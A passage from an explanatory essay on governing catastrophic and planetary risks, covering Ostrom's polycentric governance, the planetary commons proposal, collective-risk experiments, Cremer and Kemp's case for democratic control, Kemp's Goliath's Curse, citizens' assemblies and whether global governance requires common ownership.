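The nested layers of the eighth principle are one part of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies operate at different levels and none commands all the others. Ostrom had worked with this idea long before she drew up her principles. Her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the term in 1961 to describe American cities with many overlapping local governments, which reformers wanted to merge into single authorities. In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom compared police services around Indianapolis and found that small departments often served their neighbourhoods better than the large city force served similar ones.

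She applied the idea to climate change in a 2009 background paper for the World Bank. She argued that a global treaty was desirable but that waiting for one would waste time, because many useful actions also bring local benefits. A city that replaces diesel buses gets cleaner air as well as lower emissions, and a family that insulates its house saves on heating. When thousands of groups act separately, they also try different methods, and others can copy what works. She warned that polluting firms might move elsewhere, that some local schemes would be fraudulent or contradict one another, and that some people would still contribute nothing.

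Ostrom and the political scientist Michael McGinnis had already defended extending the analysis from villages to international relations in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*. They argued that many local and global problems are similar in substance and have the same underlying logic. They also thought a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for co-operation at the local level. A treaty would undermine those conditions, for example, if it protected a forest by expelling the people who had looked after it.

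Ostrom's case is considerably stronger for climate change than for the threats that most worry existential risk researchers. Emissions cuts add up, so if countries responsible for 60 per cent of emissions halve theirs, the world total falls by 30 per cent even if nobody else acts. Protection against a deliberately released pathogen depends more on the weakest country's controls, since a single lax country could become the refuge that Bostrom feared. A city also gets more side benefits from cleaner buses than a laboratory gets from turning down a profitable but dangerous experiment.

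Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) have since extended the idea to artificial intelligence for a different reason. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they make polycentric governance one of four principles for AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own names. They doubt that rational people would agree on a single ethics even after unlimited discussion, and fear that AI systems built around one would provoke resistance and weaken institutions. They would rather let communities adapt the systems to their own norms and manage the conflicts that follow. People may never agree about AI as much as herders agree on what a pasture is for. But some limits would have to bind every community, because a community that let its AI help design pathogens would endanger all the others.

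### The planetary commons proposal

*The planetary commons* (2024), by Rockström, Kotzé and colleagues, 22 natural scientists, social scientists and lawyers in all, bases a proposal for the whole Earth partly on Ostrom's work. International law already recognises four "global commons" outside national territory: the high seas and deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and, less clearly, the atmosphere. States negotiated the rules for them mainly to share access and keep a balance of power, and assumed that the Earth would stay much as it was.

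Rockström and colleagues define planetary commons by function instead of location. The category includes every large biophysical system that helps keep the planet stable and habitable, even if it lies entirely within one country. Ice sheets, ocean currents, permafrost, coral reefs, wetlands and the Amazon and Congo rainforests would all count. Outer space is a global commons, but it fits poorly into the new category because it has no such role in the Earth system.

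Proponents of planetary commons include systems inside national borders because damage can spread from one system to another. About 15 parts of the climate system may have tipping points, beyond which they change rapidly and perhaps irreversibly. Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic current that carries heat north. Heat would then build up in the Southern Ocean and speed the melting of West Antarctica, and shifting tropical rains could affect the Amazon. Under present law, Brazil controls its forest, and Denmark and Greenland control most activities on the ice, though the consequences reach everyone.

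The institutions would be nested in three layers. An overarching body would monitor all the commons, publish annual reports and make sure that solving one problem did not worsen another. Below it, each major sphere, such as the atmosphere or the oceans, would have its own arrangements, based on existing treaties where possible. In the third layer, more detailed rules would cover each forest, ice sheet or other system. The United Nations General Assembly could be the starting point for the top layer. Rockström and colleagues also suggest giving a stewardship role to the UN Trusteeship Council, which has had no territories to supervise since 1994.

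The overarching body would mostly co-ordinate, which keeps the design polycentric. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign for global democracy, welcomed the proposal and described a parliamentary body as central to it. Rockström and colleagues say only that such a body might be needed, and they mention other possibilities, such as weighted voting among states.

The proposal's economics are less moderate than its institutional details suggest. One of its legal principles is "differentiated degrowth", which presumably means that rich countries would cut their consumption more than poor ones. But the proposal would not transfer factories or laboratories to common ownership. It also does not deal directly with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, so even if it succeeded completely, it would leave most of the field's main concerns unaddressed.

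### Whose forest, and who enforces?

Rockström and colleagues expect states to join voluntarily. In *The Commons of the Anthropocene*, an essay for a wider readership, Kotzé and Rockström add that the global community would need the political and legal power to punish violations. These positions are compatible if a country agrees to the rules and then breaks them, but they don't help with a country that never joins, or one that leaves when a new government wants to clear its forest.

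One answer is a club whose members take on obligations and where outsiders pay a penalty, such as a tax on their exports to members. If membership costs a country $2 billion a year and the penalty costs $3 billion, the country is better off joining. But the club works only if its members buy enough of that country's goods. It also gives large economies the most influence, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's aim of avoiding new forms of colonialism.

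The other answer, from Kotzé and Rockström, is to leave the management of the Amazon to the countries, Indigenous peoples and communities there, and have the rest of the world pay them for it. Brazil launched a fund roughly like this, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, at the climate conference in Belém in November 2025. It is meant to pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest, with deductions for losses detected by satellite, and to pass at least a fifth of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities. At the launch, governments pledged less than $7 billion of the $25 billion the organisers wanted from them. Cleared land can earn much more than $4 a hectare, so the payments will probably persuade mainly governments that already want to keep their forests.

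Countries that contain these systems have political objections that money may not settle. In 2019 the Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro told the UN General Assembly that it was a fallacy to call the Amazon the heritage of humankind. His successor, Lula da Silva, has been much friendlier to international protection, but he still asks for compensation as the leader of a sovereign country. Many former colonies fought for the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which the General Assembly endorsed in 1962. They have reason to be suspicious when scientists, most of them Western, say that some of those resources matter to everyone.

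Critics have also challenged the science behind the proposal, which relies on the idea of nine planetary boundaries that humanity should not cross. Two of the proposal's 22 co-authors, Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, reviewed this criticism in 2020. One complaint is that deciding how much risk is acceptable takes a value judgement as well as measurement, and that a small group of experts, mostly from rich countries, made that judgement. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge the debate and want democratic participation to inform the final decisions, but they do not say who would prevail if a democratic assembly accepted more risk than the scientists advised.

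### One body for each planetary problem

In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, propose a broader plan, in which planetary institutions would have their own authority over problems that no state can manage. They complain that present global institutions are clubs of nation states. The World Health Organization, for example, depends heavily on governments to report outbreaks and let its experts in.

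Blake and Gilman assign problems to levels of government by a principle they call planetary subsidiarity. Subsidiarity, an idea with roots in Catholic social teaching and a place in European Union law, means leaving decisions to the smallest unit that can deal with them effectively. Under their proposal, the nation state would pass some powers up to planetary bodies and others down to regions and cities. A town could manage its own parks and a river basin authority its own floods, but only a planetary body could manage the total carbon dioxide in the air.

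Each planetary governing body would have a single purpose. One might protect the atmosphere and another prevent pandemics, and neither would have any say over schools, taxes or borders beyond what its task required. Separate bodies would be less able to become a world tyranny than one general government. This approach differs from Daniel Deudney's federal design, which restrains power mainly by separating control over weapons.

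But purposes are harder to keep separate than institutions. A body that controlled carbon dioxide would affect farming, transport, heating and the price of almost everything. A pandemic agency with enough power to stop a secret weapons programme would need to enter military laboratories. Such bodies might also disagree. For example, the atmosphere agency might want a biofuel crop that the pandemic agency thought would bring people closer to infected bats. Somebody would have to settle these disputes, and whoever did would begin to look like a general government.

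Applying subsidiarity also takes a good deal of judgement. Whether a city can deal with a problem "effectively" depends on how much failure people will tolerate. Someone who would accept one serious laboratory leak per century might leave laboratory safety to national regulators, while someone who would accept none would want a planetary inspectorate. Blake and Gilman say much more about where powers should go than about how states might be persuaded to give them up.

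### A shared target and a probable loss

All these proposals need people to contribute before a disaster happens. Experimenters have studied this problem with real money, beginning with Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player chose to put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, there was a set probability that everyone in the group would lose that money. Contributions were not refunded and were to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

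A fair share was €2 a round, which left a player with €20. The experimenters set the probability of loss at 90, 50 or 10 per cent, with ten groups at each level.

| Probability of loss if the group failed | Average outcome for a player if nobody gave anything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 per cent, failure was sensible for players who cared only about money, because giving nothing left them with more on average than success did. At 50 per cent the two were equal. The result at 90 per cent is worrying because half the groups still missed the target, even though success was worth five times as much as giving nothing. Each player could hope that the others would make up the difference, and groups that fell behind in the early rounds had trouble catching up.

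Everyone in that game knew the target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know it. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 from a separate fund. Players could first propose a group target and make a non-binding pledge to contribute.

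With the threshold fixed at 150, a fair share was 15 chips and cost €6. A player who held back five expensive chips while the others kept their word would save €5 but cause a loss of €15. Players who trusted the others therefore had no reason to cheat, and most groups reached the threshold. This hardly changed when the loss was uncertain and could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

In other groups, the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Above 100, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Each chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and the rest from the ordinary payment. It was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would have done best to buy every chip. Instead, co-operation collapsed and disaster became almost certain.

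In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that groups tended to succeed when it was narrow and fail when it was wide. This supports Stern's advice to invest in science, but only if research can narrow the range enough. One leading estimate puts the tipping point of the Greenland ice sheet between 0.8 and 3°C of warming. Nobody has even a rough figure for how many people could learn to make a dangerous virus before one of them released it. Still, the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that players give more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so warnings about tipping points may help even when they are imprecise.

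### From students to states

The success of five out of ten groups of students, with €40 at stake for an hour or so, can't be used to predict how often 193 governments would succeed over fifty years. Differences between treatments are better evidence of how governments would behave. When uncertainty about a threshold makes it pointless for a player to pay the last euro, the same calculation applies to a government deciding on its last billion. Theory predicted this effect before the experiments confirmed it, which gives more reason to expect it elsewhere.

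The games also leave out most of what Ostrom thought made commons work. Milinski's players could see one another's contributions but could not talk, impose fines or change the rules. Their failures are therefore better evidence about people without institutions than about the institutions she recommended. Later experiments restored some of these features. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even when the members came from different cultures, though messages had no effect on committed free riders. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* used student volunteers to compare a polycentric approach with one that relied only on global co-operation. The results, as the title indicates, favoured the polycentric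 approach.

States are also much less equal than six students with €40 each. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and poorer players tended to give up a larger share of their money than richer ones. Inequality between states is far greater. The countries that lose most from a warmer climate are also often not the ones that did most to cause it, whereas in the original game everybody who failed to pay stood to lose their own money.

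Governments also answer to voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had players elect representatives to decide for them, and vote again after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave little and held out until the fairer ones made up most of the shortfall. A group can reach its target this way, but the members who care most about avoiding the disaster have to make up for what less concerned members don't contribute.

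## The case for democratic control and the levelling of power

Some critics inside the field think concentrated power is itself one of the causes of catastrophic risk. They would rather have randomly selected citizens make major decisions about that risk than leave them to politicians, experts or companies. Their proposal would change who makes these decisions, regardless of who owns the laboratories.

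### A small group's idea of disaster

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp circulated *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, despite warnings that they might lose funding, and published a revised version as a book chapter in 2024. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", the field's dominant mixture of utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist beliefs.

These standards, like Bostrom's "crunch", would put a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They claim only that the field's most influential works draw heavily on the three beliefs, not that everyone in the field holds all of them.

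Cremer and Kemp offer thin evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but only about 26 per cent chose its main rival, deontology. By that standard, no moral theory would be representative. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, but this mostly reflects who had joined the association. They accept that an unpopular belief may still be true, but argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right and that a small, powerful minority should not choose everyone's risks based on its own theory.

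In their view, Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and discuss its goals afterwards does not avoid the problem, because people have to decide which futures would be disasters before they can tell whether they are safe. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a collapse of civilisation, but someone who cared most about freedom or equality might mind it less.

### When the remedy adds to the danger

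Attempts to prevent one catastrophe can cause another. Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk", an idea they take from climate science and disaster research. Suppose a surveillance system would reduce the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic from 5 to 3 per cent, but would create a 4 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Anyone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should reject the system, even though it would work as promised.

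Some risks of responding to a threat are physical. Particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could mask global warming, but if a war then destroyed the spraying system, the masked warming would arrive quickly. Cremer and Kemp worry more about political risks. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to strengthen their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and its provisions became a basis for mass surveillance. Fear of sudden nuclear war left the US president with sole power to order a launch.

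They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency powers, even allowing for the severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since a government with poor hospitals and roads might both lose more people and use emergency powers more often.

Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to response risk because it appears to leave only two choices. Governments may need drastic surveillance to control a continuing stream of dangerous inventions, or they could give up technological progress, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his conclusion. They are more convincing when they warn that an aspiring autocrat could quote his recommendations without the caveats.

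They would rather ask whether people could simply stop developing some technologies. Their example is the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. However, the American attempt to prolong the monsoon over Vietnam had brought little military benefit, so generals gave up little by accepting the ban. Governments would find it harder to renounce a technology that promised enormous profits or a decisive military advantage.

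For the field itself, Cremer and Kemp propose to:

- study the causes of catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are worth having
- state the moral and factual assumptions behind every risk estimate
- examine how hazards combine with social weaknesses, instead of looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone
- recruit people with more varied beliefs and backgrounds
- submit policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then wait for approval from a wider body of citizens

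The last step would shift the most power, since it would let citizens stop a policy. John and MacAskill's futures assemblies would only advise a government.

Cremer and Kemp argue that everyone has a claim to a say in humanity's future, that democracies can restrain extreme plans, and that large and varied groups make better judgements. They base the third claim on work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem has almost no bearing on real groups. An older result, Condorcet's jury theorem, shows that a group's size can make its judgements better or worse. If each of 101 independent jurors has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent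 chance, that falls to about 16 per cent. Larger groups therefore judge better only where people are more often right than wrong, and nobody can check whether they are on questions about the next thousand years.

### Goliath and his fuel

Kemp placed the argument in a long history in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliath" to mean a society made up of dominance hierarchies enforced by violence, in which rulers stand above subjects, masters above slaves and men above women. He prefers the term to "civilisation", which he considers propaganda.

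In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he named three kinds of "Goliath fuel": lootable resources, which people can easily see, steal and store; weapons that a small group can monopolise; and "caged land", which is hard to escape. People in Papua New Guinea began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but their bananas, yams and taro did not keep, and they never formed a state. Egyptian grain could last for decades in storage, and the people who grew it had little habitable land to flee to.

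Kemp argues that once a Goliath exists, the people at the top take more and more. Inequality erodes loyalty and slows the society's recovery from shocks, until a drought or invasion it might once have survived brings it down. He says that by the end of the Roman empire, the richest 1.5 per cent captured about a third of economic output. Ordinary people sometimes gained from a collapse. The Tyee (2025) reports his claim that they ate better and grew taller after the western empire fell.

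Kemp also compiled a catalogue of how long states last, named "Moros" after the Greek god of doom. According to Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, it covers about 300 states over five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and stayed high afterwards. Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's figures for average lifespan, which are 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest.

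These figures are good evidence that large states are fragile, but much weaker evidence that inequality is the reason. An old state might also have exhausted its soil, accumulated debts or lost the ability to change its laws. The end of a state may just be a change of dynasty, with little effect on most of its people. The statistical study of ageing states, led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, also covered premodern societies, which had no modern medicine, central banks or nuclear deterrents.

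Kemp sees today's world as a single global Goliath whose collapse would leave people with nowhere to go. He blames the worst dangers on a few powerful groups, such as weapons makers, big technology firms and the fossil fuel industry, which compete for profit and status. They sometimes co-operate too, as oil companies do in lobbying against climate policy. He expects these races to end in self-destruction or, if humanity is lucky, in a "silicon Goliath" whose rulers control everyone through data and automated weapons. He thinks people are less likely to replace Goliath with democratic global institutions, but he considers that outcome worth fighting for.

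This account fits nuclear arsenals very well, since a handful of governments built them in secret and still control them. It fits the threat from a lone biologist with a grudge much less well, because spreading power more evenly would not stop someone who had no wealth or office.

### What reviewers doubt

The farmer and writer Chris Smaje likes the book but thinks Kemp overstates the importance of grain. In *Remember David*, Smaje (2026) points out that Irish peasants in the nineteenth century lived largely on potatoes, supposedly a crop that helps people evade the state, yet remained firmly under British rule. States have also levied land and poll taxes for millennia, so they do not need to see the harvest. He thinks cereals made states possible mainly by feeding many people in a small area.

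Smaje's larger complaint is that Kemp treats rulers almost entirely as bandits and their subjects as people calculating how to get away. This matters for the remedy too, because a government that people obey out of loyalty or religious belief would not collapse merely because they were free to leave. Smaje also warns against replacing the old story of steady progress with one of decline from a peaceful, equal past.

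Kemp has some evidence for that peaceful past. Wismayer describes a 2013 survey by Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 Palaeolithic sites. They found only one case of mass conflict, at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, where at least 38 of 64 people seem to have died violently. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and 3,000 skeletons are a tiny sample of the people who lived in that period.

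Reviewers have been harsher on Kemp's remedies than on his history. Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) lists among them a wealth cap of $10 million, a global minimum wage and a public ledger of all transactions to prevent tax evasion. Citizens' juries would sit on company boards and certain government bodies. Kemp also suggests cancelling debts, breaking up technology and media monopolies, and halting dangerous technologies by placing them under democratic control. The Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025) calls the remedies "far too vague to inspire much confidence".

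Ted Trainer, an Australian advocate of self-sufficient local communities, criticises Kemp's reforms from the left. In Resilience's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), he calls the final pages naive because Kemp does not explain how anyone could carry out the reforms while the rich control politics. He also considers them "merely reformist" and complains that Kemp barely mentions capitalism. Trainer hopes for a collapse just large enough to end capitalism without ending everything else. Kemp, by contrast, told the German newspaper taz in the interview *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen* that people should try to prevent every kind of collapse. A more sympathetic review, Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare*, defends him against the charge of offering easy answers and notes that he calls the redistribution of power a "Herculean task".

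But Kemp also writes that reversing inequality is "surprisingly easy", chiefly through taxation. Cremer and Kemp had earlier praised the historian Walter Scheidel's evidence that inequality within countries tends to grow until war, revolution, plague or state collapse reduces it. If Scheidel is right, peaceful levelling on the scale Kemp wants would break with most of history. Kemp also calls data the new lootable resource and fears rulers who know everything about their subjects, yet the ledger's record of every transaction would be very useful to a future autocrat.

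### Assemblies by lot and by election

Kemp's political proposal is easier to test, because versions of it exist. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which he admires, began in 2016 and brought together 99 randomly selected citizens, with a judge as chair. They recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly could not change the law itself, and it mattered because parliament took up its advice and called the referendum.

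The Global Assembly of 2021 tried something similar for the whole world. Its organisers drew 100 locations by lottery, giving more densely populated places a better chance. Local organisations recruited several candidates in each location, and a second lottery chose one of them so that the group roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and other characteristics. The members, who were paid and had interpreters, spent nearly 70 hours in online meetings discussing how to respond fairly to the climate and ecological crisis.

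The assembly had 100 seats, so each member stood for about 78 million people, and most countries had no member. It presented its declaration, which called, among other things, for severe environmental destruction to become a crime, at the Glasgow climate conference that November. No government had promised to act on the results or even reply to them, and the results had little visible effect on the negotiations. The Iswe Foundation, which grew out of the project, has since worked with Brazil, host of the 2025 climate conference, towards a permanent successor.

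Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a much larger exercise in December 2022. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, in a process that Stanford researchers designed. It showed that many people can deliberate at once across languages. But Meta chose the question and kept the power to decide, so the participants had far less power than the jury Kemp wants on the company's board would have.

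Since 2007, the Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly has instead sought an elected body. National parliaments would first send some of their own members, and countries that wanted direct elections could hold them later. The campaign's supporters include the European Parliament and well over a thousand current and former legislators. The UN General Assembly could create the assembly as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, without amending the Charter or facing a great-power veto. The assembly would begin by advising and questioning UN bodies, and might gain further powers later.

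Deciding how many seats each country gets would be difficult. India has roughly 145,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, so equal seats would be absurd and strictly proportional ones would leave small countries with none. If seats were proportional to the square root of population, India would have about 380 for every one Tuvalu had. Parliaments that were not freely elected would also send delegates. Choosing citizens by lottery would partly avoid this problem, though those from dictatorships may not feel free to speak.

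Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly often mention the European Parliament, which began in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments, held its first direct elections in 1979 and gradually became a real legislature. But it developed within a community whose members had already accepted binding common law, and the UN has nothing comparable. No UN parliamentary assembly exists so far, and the 2024 Pact for the Future did not create one.

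### A vote that binds everyone

Experimenters can study whether a vote can protect people who are not there to take part. In *Cooperating with the Future*, published in *Nature* in 2014, Oliver Hauser, David Rand and two colleagues gave a group of five players a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for another group of five, the next "generation". If it took more, every later group got nothing. There was a 70 per cent chance that another generation would follow, and its members could not reward or punish the first.

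A sustainable fair share was therefore 10 units. When players decided individually, about two thirds of them took no more than that, but fewer than a quarter of the pools survived even the first generation because a minority took far more. If three players take 10 units and two take 20, for example, the total is 70 instead of the sustainable 50.

In another version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, the middle vote when the five are put in order. With votes of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the resource. The improvement disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players.

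A rough calculation helps explain the results. Assume each player independently has a two-thirds chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20.

| Who decides | What has to happen for the pool to survive | Calculated chance | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | All five want 10 | 13 per cent | Usually exhausted |
| Median vote, binding on all five | At least three want 10 | 79 per cent | Consistently preserved |
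| Median vote, binding on three | At least two of the three want 10, and so do both free players | 33 per cent | Usually exhausted |

Real groups with a fully binding vote did better than 79 per cent, probably because some players will hold back only if they expect others to do the same. A binding vote removes these players' fear of being exploited, while a partial vote does not.

Hauser's players voted directly on a limit for everybody, so nobody could gain by sending a tough negotiator. Milinski and colleagues' finding that voters chose selfish representatives seems to conflict with Hauser's result, but their players were electing people to bargain with other groups. A national referendum on dangerous research is more like Milinski's election, or like the partial vote, because it would not bind laboratories abroad. Hauser's experiment therefore supports a worldwide vote much more strongly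 than it supports democracy within one country. Its players also knew exactly where the safe limit was, which nobody knows for engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

### Impatience, secrecy and haste

Voters do not always show such concern for the future. In 2018, protests by the *gilets jaunes* forced the French government to abandon a planned rise in fuel tax. President Macron then set up a citizens' convention on the climate. After months of study, its 150 randomly selected members proposed many strict measures, including a law against ecocide, but still avoided a new carbon tax. Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" but later weakened or dropped many of them. Deliberation seems to have made the citizens more willing than the wider public to accept costs, though it did not remove the political limits on what they could propose or achieve.

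Cremer and Kemp add that publics are often more cautious than their governments, and note that some experts complain that people are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They also say that surveys show little support for using nuclear weapons, but the results depend heavily on the question. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it would spare 20,000 American soldiers. A world assembly would have given Iranians a say too, which is a better argument for global democracy than the general claim that ordinary people are careful.

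Secrecy is harder to reconcile with public control. Kemp suggests that a jury of plumbers, nurses and farmers would have stopped the first atomic test in July 1945, because Germany had already been defeated and physicists could not completely rule out that the test would ignite the atmosphere. But the government would have had to trust the jurors with the most closely guarded secret of the war. They might well have approved the test anyway, after hearing that the war with Japan was continuing and that the physicists' calculations made such a disaster look practically impossible.

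Cremer and Kemp doubt that nuclear secrecy did much to stop the bomb from spreading, and they are clear that it weakened democratic control. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen, however, could itself cause a catastrophe. Citizens could still decide which kinds of experiment to forbid, and how much risk to accept, without seeing a genetic sequence. Criminal juries already hear some evidence in private. But someone would have to decide what the citizens needed to know, and an agency that wanted its project approved could use that power to mislead them.

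An assembly also cannot meet during an emergency that lasts half an hour, roughly how long an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. It could settle some questions beforehand, such as whether a country may ever use nuclear weapons first, or who may shut down a laboratory and for how long. Officials would then act quickly within limits that citizens had set, but this works only for emergencies that somebody has anticipated.

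A well-informed public might also choose to take the risk. People in poor countries could reasonably accept a small risk of disaster from a technology expected to cure diseases that are killing their children now. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject risks that could kill a large part of the electorate, but they say that deciding which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour". That commits them to accepting some decisions they would dislike. Future generations make this harder because they would bear the loss without a vote. An assembly could reserve seats for their representatives, but living people would still have to choose those representatives.

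## Does global governance require common ownership?

A world assembly could ban an experiment without owning any laboratories. The case for collectivism rests on the claim that such a ban would fail because private owners and national governments would still have the means and motive to evade it. Wells held a similar view of the economies of 1940, while Hayek thought nearly the opposite.

The claim that global governance requires common ownership could mean three things. It might mean that governing the planet is itself a form of common ownership, which a single coherent example of global governance without common ownership would refute. It might mean that other arrangements are conceivable but would fail in practice, which depends on the hazard. Or it might mean that common ownership is the fairest way to share a technology's gains and dangers, even if safety doesn't require it. This last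 claim needs an argument of its own.

### Whose effort matters

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine whether they are provided.

| Type of good | What decides the outcome | Example | What governance has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable state or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Find someone to pay, and settle who gives the order |
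| Weakest link | The state that does least | Eradicating polio | Help states that cannot do their part and press those that will not |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Slowing climate change | Share out the burden and discourage free riding |
| Mutual restraint | Whether states refrain from something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Check that others are refraining, and make cheating costly |

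The categories are less clear-cut in practice. One reviewer of *Why Cooperate?* notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for the climate to depend on them, so a climate agreement can do without small countries. A polio campaign has to include them, because the virus can spread again from any country that still has it. Even when one rich state could afford to supply a good alone, the good may come late because that state's leaders would rather another rich state paid.

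A single hazard can also belong to several types. Only one laboratory needs to succeed for the world to have a vaccine against a new virus. Spotting the outbreak early depends on the country with the worst surveillance, and preventing an engineered outbreak depends on restraint by everyone able to cause one. Common ownership of the vaccine factory might help poor countries get doses, but it would not give a district hospital the ability to test for the disease.

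Collectivists have their best case where safety depends on mutual restraint, because the owner of a dangerous activity has a lasting reason to continue it. That argument doesn't apply to asteroids, since no owner profits from an impact.

### Ten states and one risky activity

Suppose each of ten states can gain 2 from a risky activity, such as a certain kind of virus research. Each state that does so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which every state would lose 100. The active state loses 1 on average from the added risk, so its net gain is 1. Each of the other nine also loses 1 on average, but the active state has no reason to count their losses.

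If all ten go ahead, each gains 2 and faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, which leaves it 8 worse off on average than if nobody had started. Yet no state would want to stop alone, because it would give up a gain of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1. This is a version of the prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999) points out that when states face such a choice only once, the collective good is lost if each decides for itself.

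A treaty could remove the temptation with any penalty above 1. At 1.5, for example, an active state would end up 0.5 worse off than an inactive one. A central enforcer could instead close the laboratories, eliminating the gain of 2. Or the ten states could own all the laboratories jointly and split the proceeds. Each laboratory would then bring every state a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 1, so no state would want to open one.

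Common ownership works in this example, but so do the other two arrangements, neither of which transfers any property. Global governance therefore doesn't logically require common ownership, though Schuster and Woods never claimed that it does.

In this example, common ownership would reduce the danger only if it extended across several countries. If each of the ten governments nationalised its own laboratories, each would still gain 2 and lose 1 from every laboratory it ran, so socialism in one country, or in all ten separately, would leave the danger unchanged. Three states that pooled their laboratories would have a reason to close them, because each laboratory brings the three a gain of 2 and a combined loss of 3. But the other seven would keep theirs running unless they also formed pools of at least three.

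A levy could also make states bear those losses, without common ownership. Suppose each active state had to pay 9, equal to the harm it does to the other nine. A state that stood to gain 12 from the research would pay and proceed, while one that stood to gain 2 would not. A common owner would make the same decisions, because the research does a total harm of 10.

A collectivist can fairly object that the example takes the penalty for granted. Punishing a trading partner is expensive, so each state may leave it to the others. But common ownership has this problem too. If the ten states pool their laboratories, one of them can still build another in secret and keep the whole gain, and somebody has to stop it. Common ownership on this scale therefore depends on effective global governance already existing.

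### When ownership might be the only thing that works

A penalty of 1.5 is enough only if inspectors catch more than two cheats in three. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to exceed 100, which is as bad for the cheat as the disaster itself. Few governments would believe such a threat or carry it out.

Common ownership can make enforcement easier by changing what inspectors look for. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of noticing that a lawful laboratory is being misused, but a 60 per cent chance of noticing a laboratory that ought not to exist. If only an international body may run such laboratories, the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from above 20 times the gain from cheating to about 1.7 times. A complete ban would give inspectors an equally clear rule and would be simpler, so common ownership is better only when the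 activity is too valuable to give up.

Penalties can also come too late to prevent anything, as when a government can turn a civilian plant into a weapons plant in three months and other governments need six to agree on a response. Putting international staff in charge might gain some time, but the plant would still be in the host country, whose soldiers could reach it within an hour.

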